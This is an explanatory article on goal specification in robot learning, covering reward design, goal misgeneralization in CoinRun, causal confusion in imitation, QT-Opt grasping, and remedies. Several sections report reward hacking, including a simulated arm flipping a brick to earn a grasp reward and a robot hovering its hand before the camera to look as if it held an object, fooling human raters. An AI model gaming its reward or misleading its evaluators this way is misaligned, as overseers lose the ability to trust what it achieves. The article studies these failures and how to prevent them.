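# Making a robot pursue the intended task: goal specification and instruction-following in multi-task robot learning

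## What it takes to give a robot a task

In robot learning, goal specification is the problem of telling a robot that learns from data what counts as doing its task. Classical automation mostly avoids this problem. On a production line, engineers arrange the parts and the timing so that one prepared motion does the job, and human supervisors step in when it doesn't. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the university textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, contrast this with robots that have to act in situations nobody could list in advance. Such a robot needs a statement of its task and training that ties its behaviour to that statement. If either is flawed, the robot may skilfully do something nobody asked for.

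Suppose someone wants a robot arm to open the middle drawer in a cabinet of three stacked drawers. Another person would understand the request from the words "open the middle drawer." With a robot that learns, engineers have to convey the request through a training signal, and every such signal leaves out part of what is wanted.

### Observations, actions and two ways of training

At each moment the robot receives an observation, consisting of images from one or more cameras and usually the angles of its joints and the state of its gripper. A learned function called the policy turns this observation into an action, which is a command to the motors, such as moving the hand two centimetres forward. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers. After the robot acts, the scene changes and the policy runs again on a new observation. Information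 about the intended task, such as the words "middle drawer", has to be added to this loop, either as a further input to the policy or through the signal that trains it.

In reinforcement learning the robot tries things out and receives a number, the reward, at every step. For the cabinet, the reward could be 1 once the middle drawer is open and 0 until then. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, the description of an open-source library for robot learning, give this objective as a sum over time steps. Written out term by term, it is

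$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma\,r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T}r_T\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories (whole runs of observations and actions) that can result from following $\pi$. The factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less. Many algorithms find the best policy using a function $Q^*(x,u)$, the expected total reward from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterward. The robot then picks the action with the highest value. Only the rewards $r_t$ specify the drawer task.

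Behaviour cloning does without a reward. A person steers the arm by remote control and opens the drawer, say, fifty times, while a computer records what the cameras saw and what the person commanded. Training then makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,a_t,\ell)\sim D}\left[\log p_{\theta}(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's numbers, $D$ for the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for observation and action, and $\ell$ for an instruction in words, if there is one. *Motus* (2025), which describes a recent robot model, has the objective in nearly this form, except that the policy there predicts a short run of future actions at once.

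Cadene and colleagues list not having to design a reward among the advantages of behavior cloning. But the task's objective is then only implicit in what the demonstrator did, as Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ratatouille*, a study of robots that drive among pedestrians. A dissertation, *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), treats the cloning loss as a surrogate, because it rewards resemblance to the recordings when the goal is a high success rate. An error of a few millimetres at the handle may barely lower the likelihood that training maximizes, yet still leave the drawer shut.

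### Five ways to specify a drawer

The oldest way to give a robot a task is to write the reward by hand. For example, to train a robot to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet, an engineer fits a sensor to that drawer and gives the robot a reward of 1 when the drawer has moved fifteen centimetres. Because the reward depends only on that drawer's movement, the robot also gets full reward if it opens all three drawers or tips the cabinet until the middle one slides out. The method also requires a drawer sensor, which kitchens do not have.

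A success detector takes the sensor's place. People label camera images as showing success or failure, and a classifier learns to give the verdict. Cadene and colleagues recommend learned classifiers over "brittle hand-crafted rewards", and cite work in which such classifiers, together with earlier data and well-aimed human interventions, brought robots to near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks within one to two hours of real-world training. What remains open is the verdict on any image unlike the labelled ones, for instance when the arm hides the drawer from the camera. (Reward models, which grade an execution against an instruction instead of passing or failing it, inherit the difficulty.)

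One can also give the robot a photograph of the cabinet with its middle drawer open. But a photograph specifies too much. It also shows the mug on top of the cabinet and the angle of the afternoon light, and nothing in it marks which details matter. If someone has since moved the mug, the robot can't tell from the photograph whether it has to put the mug back.

Demonstrations are ambiguous because many task descriptions fit the same recordings. Fifty clips of a hand opening the middle drawer fit "open the middle drawer". They fit "open the drawer with the steel handle" equally well if that drawer had the only steel handle, and "repeat this movement" if the cabinet never moved.

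A sentence can name the drawer directly and is very easy to change, which is much of its appeal for a robot with many tasks. It leaves out how far to pull, how hard, and what to do about the glass leaning against the front. More importantly, its words affect the robot only to the extent that training has connected them with actions. Policies that take the task as an input, whether as a number, a picture or a sentence, are called goal-conditioned. *DreamFormer* (2026) describes an earlier example, MCIL, a single policy trained by imitation that accepts either a goal picture or a sentence. It learned from recordings of unstructured play, only about 1% of which had a language description.

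### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the engineer's sensor registers any movement of the middle drawer, and the robot learns to shake the cabinet. Because the specification is wrong, the robot can satisfy it without doing the intended task. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking when the specification is a reward.

Now suppose the reward is right and the robot receives it only for opening the middle drawer. In every training cabinet, the middle drawer happened to have the steel handle, and the robot learned to open the drawer with the steel handle. When a new cabinet has its steel handle on the bottom drawer, the robot competently opens that drawer instead. "Open the steel-handled drawer" is a proxy goal, one that agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it later. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in a new situation after training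 with a correct signal.

The robot may instead reach for the middle handle, but its fingers slip. This failure comes from a lack of capability, as most failures of real robots probably do.

The middle drawer stays shut in both of the last two cases, but extra practice affects them differently. A thousand more hours with handles would cure the slipping robot, but would make the steel-handle robot better at opening the wrong drawer. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a policy that plans by using one learned model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to score those predictions. Better predictions mean fewer slips, but if the scoring is systematically off, they also mean more competent planning towards the wrong outcome.

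Specification gaming is fairly easy to tell from the other two, at least in principle, by scoring the failed episode with the training reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system which exploits a bad reward scores highly on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. A high score therefore means the specification is at fault. If the score is low, deciding between the two remaining candidates requires a criterion for when behaviour is aimed at something.

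### Agents, devices and a coin

Langosco and colleagues take their criterion from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, who distinguished agents from devices. An agent, in this sense, is a policy that acts so as to bring about some goal. A device is a fixed rule that maps observations to actions, with no goal behind it. Given a recorded trajectory $\tau$, one computes how probable it is under each hypothesis:

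$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and the second over possible devices $d$. Each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight given to a candidate before the trajectory is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. The same calculation indicates which goal best fits the behaviour. For example, a straight reach to the bottom handle followed by a clean pull is likely for an agent aiming for the bottom drawer, but very unlikely for an arbitrary rule.

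Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using trajectories built to represent each kind of case. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis (lower means more probable), giving a probability of 0.9999 for an agent. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of an agent fell to about 0.07. The criterion therefore works where one can list every goal. They concede that in large environments a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and the sums quickly become intractable. With a real robot arm and cabinet, people have to judge by eye.

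Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, against a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

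"Reach the end" is a loose description, since the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. The experimenters tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it, so "move right" fits better. But the critic, the part of the same system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy from the one guiding the agent's movement, even though both were trained together on the same correct reward.

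The 2022 result comes from small networks in a game, and the experiment was designed to produce it. Still, it shows that the coin had little to do with what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had collected misplaced coins only by bumping into them.

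Langosco and colleagues expect a robot to learn a proxy that is easier to learn than the intended goal, because it rests on simpler features or comes with more frequent feedback. In one of their maze experiments, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It had generalized by colour, although its training was also consistent with shape being the goal. The same ambiguity exists between "middle" and "steel-handled".

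### Why a correct specification does not suffice

Shah and colleagues give the general reason. Training selects a function for its score on the training data. If two functions score equally well there but behave differently elsewhere, which one training selects depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm, and on chance. This can happen even when all the feedback is correct, because feedback on a finite set of cabinets is always incomplete.

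Shah and colleagues' definition differs from that of Langosco and colleagues in two ways. It applies to any learning system, with or without rewards, and it adds a condition about ability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task there quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without tuning, that behaviour can be viewed as doing the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. For example, if ten more demonstrations on the new cabinet are enough to send the arm to the middle drawer, the model counts as already capable of the task. Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional, and it depends heavily on what counts as "quickly". An advantage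 of the definition is that it doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue one.

The obvious remedy is to vary the training, using cabinets with the steel handle at the top, at the bottom, or missing. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more often, but 2% won't necessarily be enough for other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that such cases can be too rare to help. Suppose the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. A robot that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 in each of these situations and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. Real training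 only gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, so if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a robot that always goes for the steel handle counts as fully trained.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary picks the training situations in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, so a policy that ignores the intended goal will be trained on the cabinets where it fails. They prove that a near-optimal policy under this objective cannot misgeneralize within the range of situations available to the adversary. In simulated grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though some of the policies still pursued the proxy. The approach also assumes that the reward stays correct in odd and rare situations, where a written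 reward or a success detector is least reliable.

### Proxy goals without a reward

Behaviour cloning has no reward to game, and every action in the data comes from a person who was doing the intended task. But the policy is trained only to predict the demonstrator's actions, so it can rely on anything in the observation that helps with prediction. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy can predict braking from the light and fit the recordings very well, but fail on the road, where the light stays off until the policy itself brakes.

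They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and in video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action as a small number in a corner of the screen. The policy given this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had almost twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38). In both cases, testing on held-out demonstrations, the usual check on a cloned policy, ranked the worse policy higher.

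*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a more ordinary failure of cloned policies, in which an early mistake takes the robot into a state the demonstrator rarely visited, where further mistakes are more likely. An arm that drifts off course this way lacks capability, whereas the policy in the dashboard light example consistently does what it learned.

The scene itself can mislead a robot that takes instructions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. They trained it further on two sets of real demonstrations, each with its own camera position and its own instruction. When they then gave the second set's instruction with the camera in the first set's position, the robot carried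 out the first set's instruction. It had learned a visual shortcut, inferring the task from the camera view and ignoring the instruction.

Their analysis explains why pooled robot data invites this. Imagine that one laboratory films its cabinet from the left and records only "open the middle drawer", while another films from the right and records only "open the top drawer". For two such collections with nothing in common, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

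$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of viewpoints and of tasks inside each collection. With one viewpoint and one task apiece, $C=0$ and the link is perfect, so a policy that never reads the instruction can fit every recording. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each laboratory, $C=8$ and the link drops to a third. It vanishes when both laboratories record the same drawers from the same angles, because the view then carries no information about which drawer the person meant.

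## One success condition: learning to grasp any object with QT-Opt

A robot with only one task has no instruction it could ignore, so what it learns depends on its success condition and where it practises. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google, later joined by its sister company X, trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. The only condition for success was that the gripper held an object, no matter which, at the end of the attempt.

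### Checking a grasp without a person

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. Each had a two-finger gripper, an over-the-shoulder camera and a metal bin of household and office objects. In two months the arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts. People only switched the system on and swapped the objects, so the robots had to label their own attempts as successes or failures.

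The first check was whether the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart, presumably because something was between them. Because this check often missed thin objects, Levine and colleagues added a drop test. The arm moved out of view and the camera photographed the bin. The robot then opened its gripper over the bin, and the camera took a second photograph. The two photographs were almost identical unless the robot had grasped an object, which would then appear only in the second.

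The successor, QT-Opt (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), uses the drop test. A computer subtracts one of the test's two images from the other and records a success if the difference exceeds a threshold. The robot receives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. In the final version, the robot also has to signal that the grasp is complete by issuing a stop command, and it earns the 1 only if its gripper is above a set height at that moment. Each step before the end carries a penalty of 0.05 to encourage speed, and an attempt lasts at most 20 steps.

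Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed 28 grasps by their best policy that had been labeled failures and found that 3 were successes. They suspect that the image comparison can overlook small objects. They describe reviewing only failures, so this doesn't show how often failed grasps were labeled successes. Many of the other failures involved a soft toy octopus. The robot would lift it by one leg and give the stop command, and the toy would slip out as the arm rose further. Those labels were correct, but the robot had given the command too soon. The researchers note that they could have required a greater height before stopping, which would have exposed the weak grip earlier.

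### From one number at the end to a choice at every step

A single reward of 1 after as many as twenty steps doesn't indicate which steps helped. Levine and colleagues had largely avoided this difficulty. Their network used the current image to estimate the probability that moving the hand to a given place and closing it there would produce a grasp. They treated the route to that place as irrelevant, which is wrong whenever the hand bumps into something on the way. They acknowledged this and found the approximation good enough in practice, but a robot trained this way can't learn to make such contact deliberately.

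QT-Opt instead learns a Q-function, the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state consists of the camera image, the height of the gripper and whether it is open. An action combines a movement of the hand, a turn about the vertical axis, and commands to open, close or stop. Training adjusts the network so that $Q(s,a)$ comes closer to a target computed from the next state $s'$:

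$$Q_T(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,V(s'),\qquad V(s')=\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\bar\theta_i}\Big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta_1}(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next state.

Suppose the gripper holds a block high above the bin, so that stopping now is certain to earn the 1. The target for "stop" is then 1. For an action that leads to this situation, the target is $-0.05+0.9\times 1=0.85$, and for the action before that it is $-0.05+0.9\times 0.85=0.715$. In this way, value spreads backwards from the final check to the moves that led to it. Ten steps before the end it is only about 0.02, which favours quick grasps. Pushing a block away from its neighbours earns nothing by itself, but it gets a high value if a grasp is likely to follow.

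The minimum in the formula guards against overestimates. When a network's estimates are uncertain for many actions, the highest estimate is often too high. QT-Opt therefore keeps two older copies of the network, $\bar\theta_1$ and $\bar\theta_2$, and uses the lower of their estimates. In a comparison on the real robots, this raised the success rate from 63% to 81%.

Because the hand can move by any distance in any direction, the computer cannot score every possible action. It samples 64 candidates, has the network score them, and keeps the best 6. It then fits a normal distribution to those 6, samples 64 new candidates from it and selects again. The robot makes the move selected in this second round, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts over. The computer also uses this search to find the best next action when it calculates a target.

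Purely random movements would almost never have earned a reward to learn from, so the robots began with a simple script. It lowered the open gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again, which worked in 15 to 30% of attempts. Once the learned policy succeeded in 50% of attempts, it took over collecting data. Over four months, seven arms made 580,000 attempts on more than 1,000 objects, which took about 800 robot hours in total.

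### What the robots learned to do

In the main test, each of the seven robots made 102 attempts on objects that had not appeared in training. A policy trained only on the stored attempts succeeded 87% of the time. After further training, during which the robots made another 28,000 attempts, it succeeded 96% of the time. The method of Levine and colleagues succeeded 78% of the time in the same test. The gap between QT-Opt and that method was much smaller when one robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects (76% against 72%), partly because the last small objects tended to lodge in corners that the gripper couldn't reach.

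The robots also did things that nobody had specified. Kalashnikov and colleagues gave them a toy puzzle whose interlocking blocks were too wide to grip until separated. Robots using QT-Opt separated a block and picked it up in 19 of 24 attempts, compared with 13 of 24 using the earlier method. When the experimenters pushed a tennis ball away as the fingers were about to close on it, the robots followed and caught it in 28 of 38 attempts with QT-Opt and 4 of 25 with the earlier method. One robot knocked over a ketchup bottle that was easier to grasp lying down. Others let go of a poor grip and took a better one. Irpan and Pastor (2018), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, explain that such behaviours emerged because they improve grasp success in the long run.

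A robot that can learn through training to pull a puzzle apart could also learn an unwanted way to earn the reward, if one were available. Here the unexpected behaviors were welcome because each ended with an object in the gripper, as the engineers wanted.

These results no longer reflect current practice. According to the research organization Epoch AI, most robot manipulation today starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) describes one for grasping, GraspVLA, which learned from a billion simulated frames and from internet images with boxes marking the objects.

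### Why so short a condition was enough

One reason is that a machine could check it. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review partly by the same researchers, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) call the reward a major challenge for robots that learn from camera images. The reward has to come from those images too, and computing it may require a hand-built vision system or many sensors in the scene. The drop test needs neither, and it doesn't have to identify the object, because anything that lands in the bin counts. The arms could therefore keep practising at night and on weekends with nobody in the room.

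It is also hard for the robot to pass the test without holding anything. It can pass by luck, but usually only by actually grasping an object. In Levine and colleagues' set-up, completely random commands succeeded in 10 to 30% of attempts. Learning depends on such luck, because a robot can learn very little from a reward it never gets. An empty gripper would pass only if the bin changed between the two photographs for some other reason, perhaps because a ball was still rolling. A simulated hand has fooled people judging it from video by hovering in front of an object so that it only looked held. That trick would not work here, because the arm leaves the picture before the comparison starts.

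The most important reason, though, is that the success condition covered nearly everything anyone wanted, which was to get any object out of a bin. Irpan and Pastor write that nothing about QT-Opt is specific to grasping besides the definition of the reward. That is fair as a description of the algorithm, but the physical setup also defined a good deal of the task. The engineers chose the objects and set hard limits on the workspace so that the arm would not hit its surroundings. The gripper could only approach from above, which, as Ibarz and colleagues note, simplified some safety problems. Each of these choices ruled out some bad behaviour that the reward would otherwise have had to penalize.

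### "Hand me the red cup"

If the same arm were at a kitchen table and someone asked it for the red cup, it would still have to hold an object, but holding just any object would no longer be enough.

The drop test only detects that something fell into the bin, so a fork would pass even if the robot had been asked for a cup. *Grasp2Vec* (2018) instead rewards the robot for picking up the requested object. Its network represents an image of a scene as the sum of the objects in it, so the difference between the representations before and after a grasp represents the object the robot removed. The reward depends on how closely this matches the requested object. In simulation, robots trained with this reward picked the right object at least 78% of the time if they had seen it in training. Identifying an object is harder than detecting that one is present, and the reward now depends on a learned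 representation that can be wrong.

How the robot grips the object also matters. If its fingers close around a cup's handle, the other person has nowhere convenient to take the cup. In its summary of a paper by Ortenzi and co-authors, the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies describes a robot that picks up a package securely and without damage but covers the barcode with its gripper, so the firm can't track the delivery. QT-Opt's condition would count this grasp as a success. Datasets can now label the grip separately. In *DexVLG*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated grasps whose captions name the part of the object and the style of the grasp, so that an instruction can specify both.

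The robot should also deliver the cup undamaged, but QT-Opt's reward is the same for a gentle grasp and for one that cracks the cup. The robots broke things, mostly their own gripper fingers. In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) trained several variants of QT-Opt on the same real-world recordings. Their networks predicted a range of possible returns instead of only the average, so a policy could give extra weight to bad outcomes or to good ones. Over 210 attempts each, ordinary QT-Opt succeeded 70% of the time and lost four fingers, while the best cautious variant succeeded 87.6% of the time, and three cautious variants together lost one finger. A variant that favoured good outcomes also lost four fingers and threw objects out of the bin, but it succeeded 78.1% of the time, more often than ordinary QT-Opt.

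Bodnar and colleagues say there were too few breakages for statistical significance. But the comparison of success rates is enough to show that a robot can improve by the stated success condition and still handle objects roughly, so anyone who cares about breakage has to measure it.

Caution also caused problems. When trying to pick up paper cup sleeves, which are difficult to grip, the cautious robots often kept looking for an ideal position and never tried to grasp. In simulation, one very cautious policy tended to stop immediately. Each step carried a small penalty, meant only to make the robots faster, but it led a policy that gave heavy weight to bad outcomes to favor stopping at once, which incurred no penalty.

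Finally, after grasping the cup, the robot has to keep it upright if there is coffee in it, bring it to the person, and let go only when that person has hold of it. QT-Opt's reward covers none of this. Its robots dropped whatever they had picked up, because that was how the system checked whether they had been holding anything.

So the request contains at least four further conditions, and the drop test checks none of them. A robot can keep the general skill of grasping and add the rest separately, as in *Adaptive Vision-Language Grasping via Composable Foundation Priors and Generalizable Grasp Synthesis* (2026), which combines a base grasping policy with modules that adapt the grasp to the task. Each addition still needs its own data or check, and a different request needs different additions. For example, a robot that puts the cup in the sink has to let go with nobody holding it. Writing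 a test by hand for every such task soon becomes impractical, and MT-Opt, the multi-task successor to QT-Opt, used learned success detectors instead. In *The Task Specification Problem*, Agrawal (2022) argues that the main challenge in building a robot butler is how people transfer their knowledge to it, not the hardware or the learning algorithms. QT-Opt is some evidence for his view, since the algorithm did well on a task its designers could state in one line.

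## Rewards satisfied in the wrong way: the flipped brick and the faked grasp

The instruction "put this brick on that one" is short, but a robot that moves at random will almost never carry it out. Engineers therefore reward some of the intermediate steps, each of which needs its own test. In 2017, a simulated robot arm passed one such test in an unintended way, by turning a brick over.

### The flipped brick

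In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) simulated two Lego Duplo bricks and an arm with a three-fingered gripper. The arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one brick and stack it on the other. Its policy received the exact positions of the bricks instead of camera images.

With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm learned nothing. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. The version that worked pays, at every step,

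$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked}\\ 0.25+0.25\,\big(1-\tanh^2(w_2d_2)\big) & \text{if the arm has only grasped the first brick}\\ 0.125 & \text{if the fingers have only reached it}\\ 0.125\,\big(1-\tanh^2(w_1d_1)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance from the fingers to the first brick, and $d_2$ is the distance from that brick to its place on top of the second. The constants $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how fast the bonuses shrink with distance. Each expression in large brackets equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly towards 0, so the reward rises a little with every centimetre of progress.

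To detect a grasp, the program checked whether the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which Popov and colleagues took to be possible only if the arm was holding it. Whether that is true depends on which point of the brick the program measures. While they were still designing the reward, they used the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick. They mention this in a single sentence, but *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made it one of the field's standard examples. In a later reply to comments on *Specification gaming*, Krakovna specified that the arm received a fixed reward whenever the brick's bottom face, meaning the face that is underneath when the brick is upright, was more than 3 cm up.

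Take a brick 4 cm tall, for illustration. The heights in centimetres are then:

| Position of the brick | Underside | Centre | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Upright in the gripper, 3.5 cm up | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Upside down on the table | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the reward requires the brick's underside to be at least 3 cm high, the robot can earn it by either lifting the brick or flipping it over. Flipping is easier because the arm doesn't have to keep hold of the brick afterwards. Applying the same threshold to the brick's lowest point would reward only lifting.

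Even so, flipping probably didn't earn the highest total reward available. If the faulty version gave the same rewards as the final one, an arm that flipped the brick at step 20 would receive 0.25 for each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. An arm that grasped the brick at step 20 and stacked it at step 50 would receive 7.5 for holding it and 100 for the stack, or 107.5 in total. These totals ignore discounting and the distance bonuses. So the arm had learned to get the first reward it could easily reach, and small changes to a flip don't lead to a stack.

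Popov and colleagues had other problems with the shaping rewards. In one case, the arm didn't stack the brick because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. In another, it learned a grip that was useless for stacking.

To repair the test, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, though they point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Designers can also restrict shaping to potential-based bonuses. Such a bonus rewards progress and subtracts that reward when the robot loses the progress, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses can change the best policy. In the video game Coast Runners, an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along a race course circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished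 the race.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping, by starting each attempt at some point along a successful run by an already trained policy. The arm sometimes had only the last few movements left to make, so a reward of 1 for a stack was enough, and the arm learned the task within a million steps in every training run. This method removes the grasp test and any reward for flipping the brick, but it requires a policy or person that can already do the task.

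### The faked grasp

A person who saw the flipped brick would not have called it a grasp. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written reward with human judgments. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If the rewards it assigns to the steps of two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

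$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

With $R_1=2$ and $R_2=1$, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 73%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if she chose the first clip and 1.31 if she chose the second, so surprising choices change the rewards most. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward.

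Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. They train several copies of the reward model and ask people about the pairs of clips on which the copies disagree most, although on some tasks this made the results worse. On a set of simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

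In another simulation, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed on screen to be holding the object.

A single camera makes this possible because its image records the direction of each point but not the distance. If a point is $X$ to the right of the camera's axis and $Z$ in front of the lens, its horizontal position in the image is proportional to $X/Z$. For a ball 10 cm to the right and 100 cm away, this ratio is 0.1. It is also 0.1 for a hand 8 cm to the right and 80 cm away, so the hand appears to be at the ball even though it is 20 cm closer to the camera. The hand looks a quarter larger than it would beside the ball, but that is easy to miss in a clip lasting a second or two. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A second camera at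 the side would also have shown the gap.

More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped. If people judge a hovering hand to be a grasp, the reward model that best predicts their judgments will reward hovering. Christiano and colleagues collect comparisons throughout training because the policy could otherwise exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. That works when people reject the strange new behaviour, but here they approved the hovering hand.

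### Images that fool a success detector

People can't judge every step of a long training run, so engineers often train a success detector in advance and use its output as the reward. A common reward is $\log p(\text{success}\mid\text{image})$, which tends to rise gradually as the robot gets closer to finishing the task.

Suppose the task is to push a mug onto a coaster. The detector learns from photographs of the finished task and photographs of failures, taken while the arm moved at random. In most of the failures, the hand is far from the coaster. Checking whether the hand is beside the coaster therefore separates the two sets almost as well as checking whether the mug is on it, and the detector may rely on the hand's position. If it does, the policy gets a high reward during reinforcement learning as soon as it holds an empty hand beside the coaster. The training photographs included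 no such failure because random movements hardly ever produced one. A detector can therefore be right about 99% of ordinary images and still be useless as a reward, since training steers the policy towards the images it gets wrong.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, counter this by continuing to train the detector. Their method, VICE, starts from examples of success. The policy acts for a while, the detector learns to tell the examples from the states the policy just visited, the policy trains on rewards from the updated detector, and the cycle repeats. If the hand hovers beside the coaster, images of it hovering enter the detector's training set as failures, and the reward for hovering disappears.

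Real successes by the policy enter the set as failures too, which looks like a mistake. But when a detector trains on equal numbers of examples and policy states, its best possible output for a state is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is how common the state is among the examples and $b$ is how common it is among the policy's states. For the empty hand $a$ is 0, so the output is 0 however often the policy goes there. For a mug on the coaster, the output stays near one half even after the policy succeeds as often as the examples do. (The detector in VICE has a slightly different form, which also takes account of how likely the policy was to choose each action.)

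Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to crawl to a point 3 m away. It finished on average 2.71 m from the goal with a detector trained only once, against states from a random policy, and 0.64 m away with VICE. A simulated arm that had to push a cylinder also did much better with VICE. In both tasks VICE outperformed a reward of 1 for truly being at the goal, probably because its reward rises gradually, which guides the search. Each figure is an average over only five runs, and the four-legged robot's results varied a lot between runs.

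Besides giving examples of what success looks like, the engineer has to specify when it should happen. Fu and colleagues let the engineer require success either at every step or at least once. A simulated running robot kept about the same average distance from its target in both cases, but its closest distance was 0.97 when it had to reach the target only once and 2.01 when it had to be there at every step.

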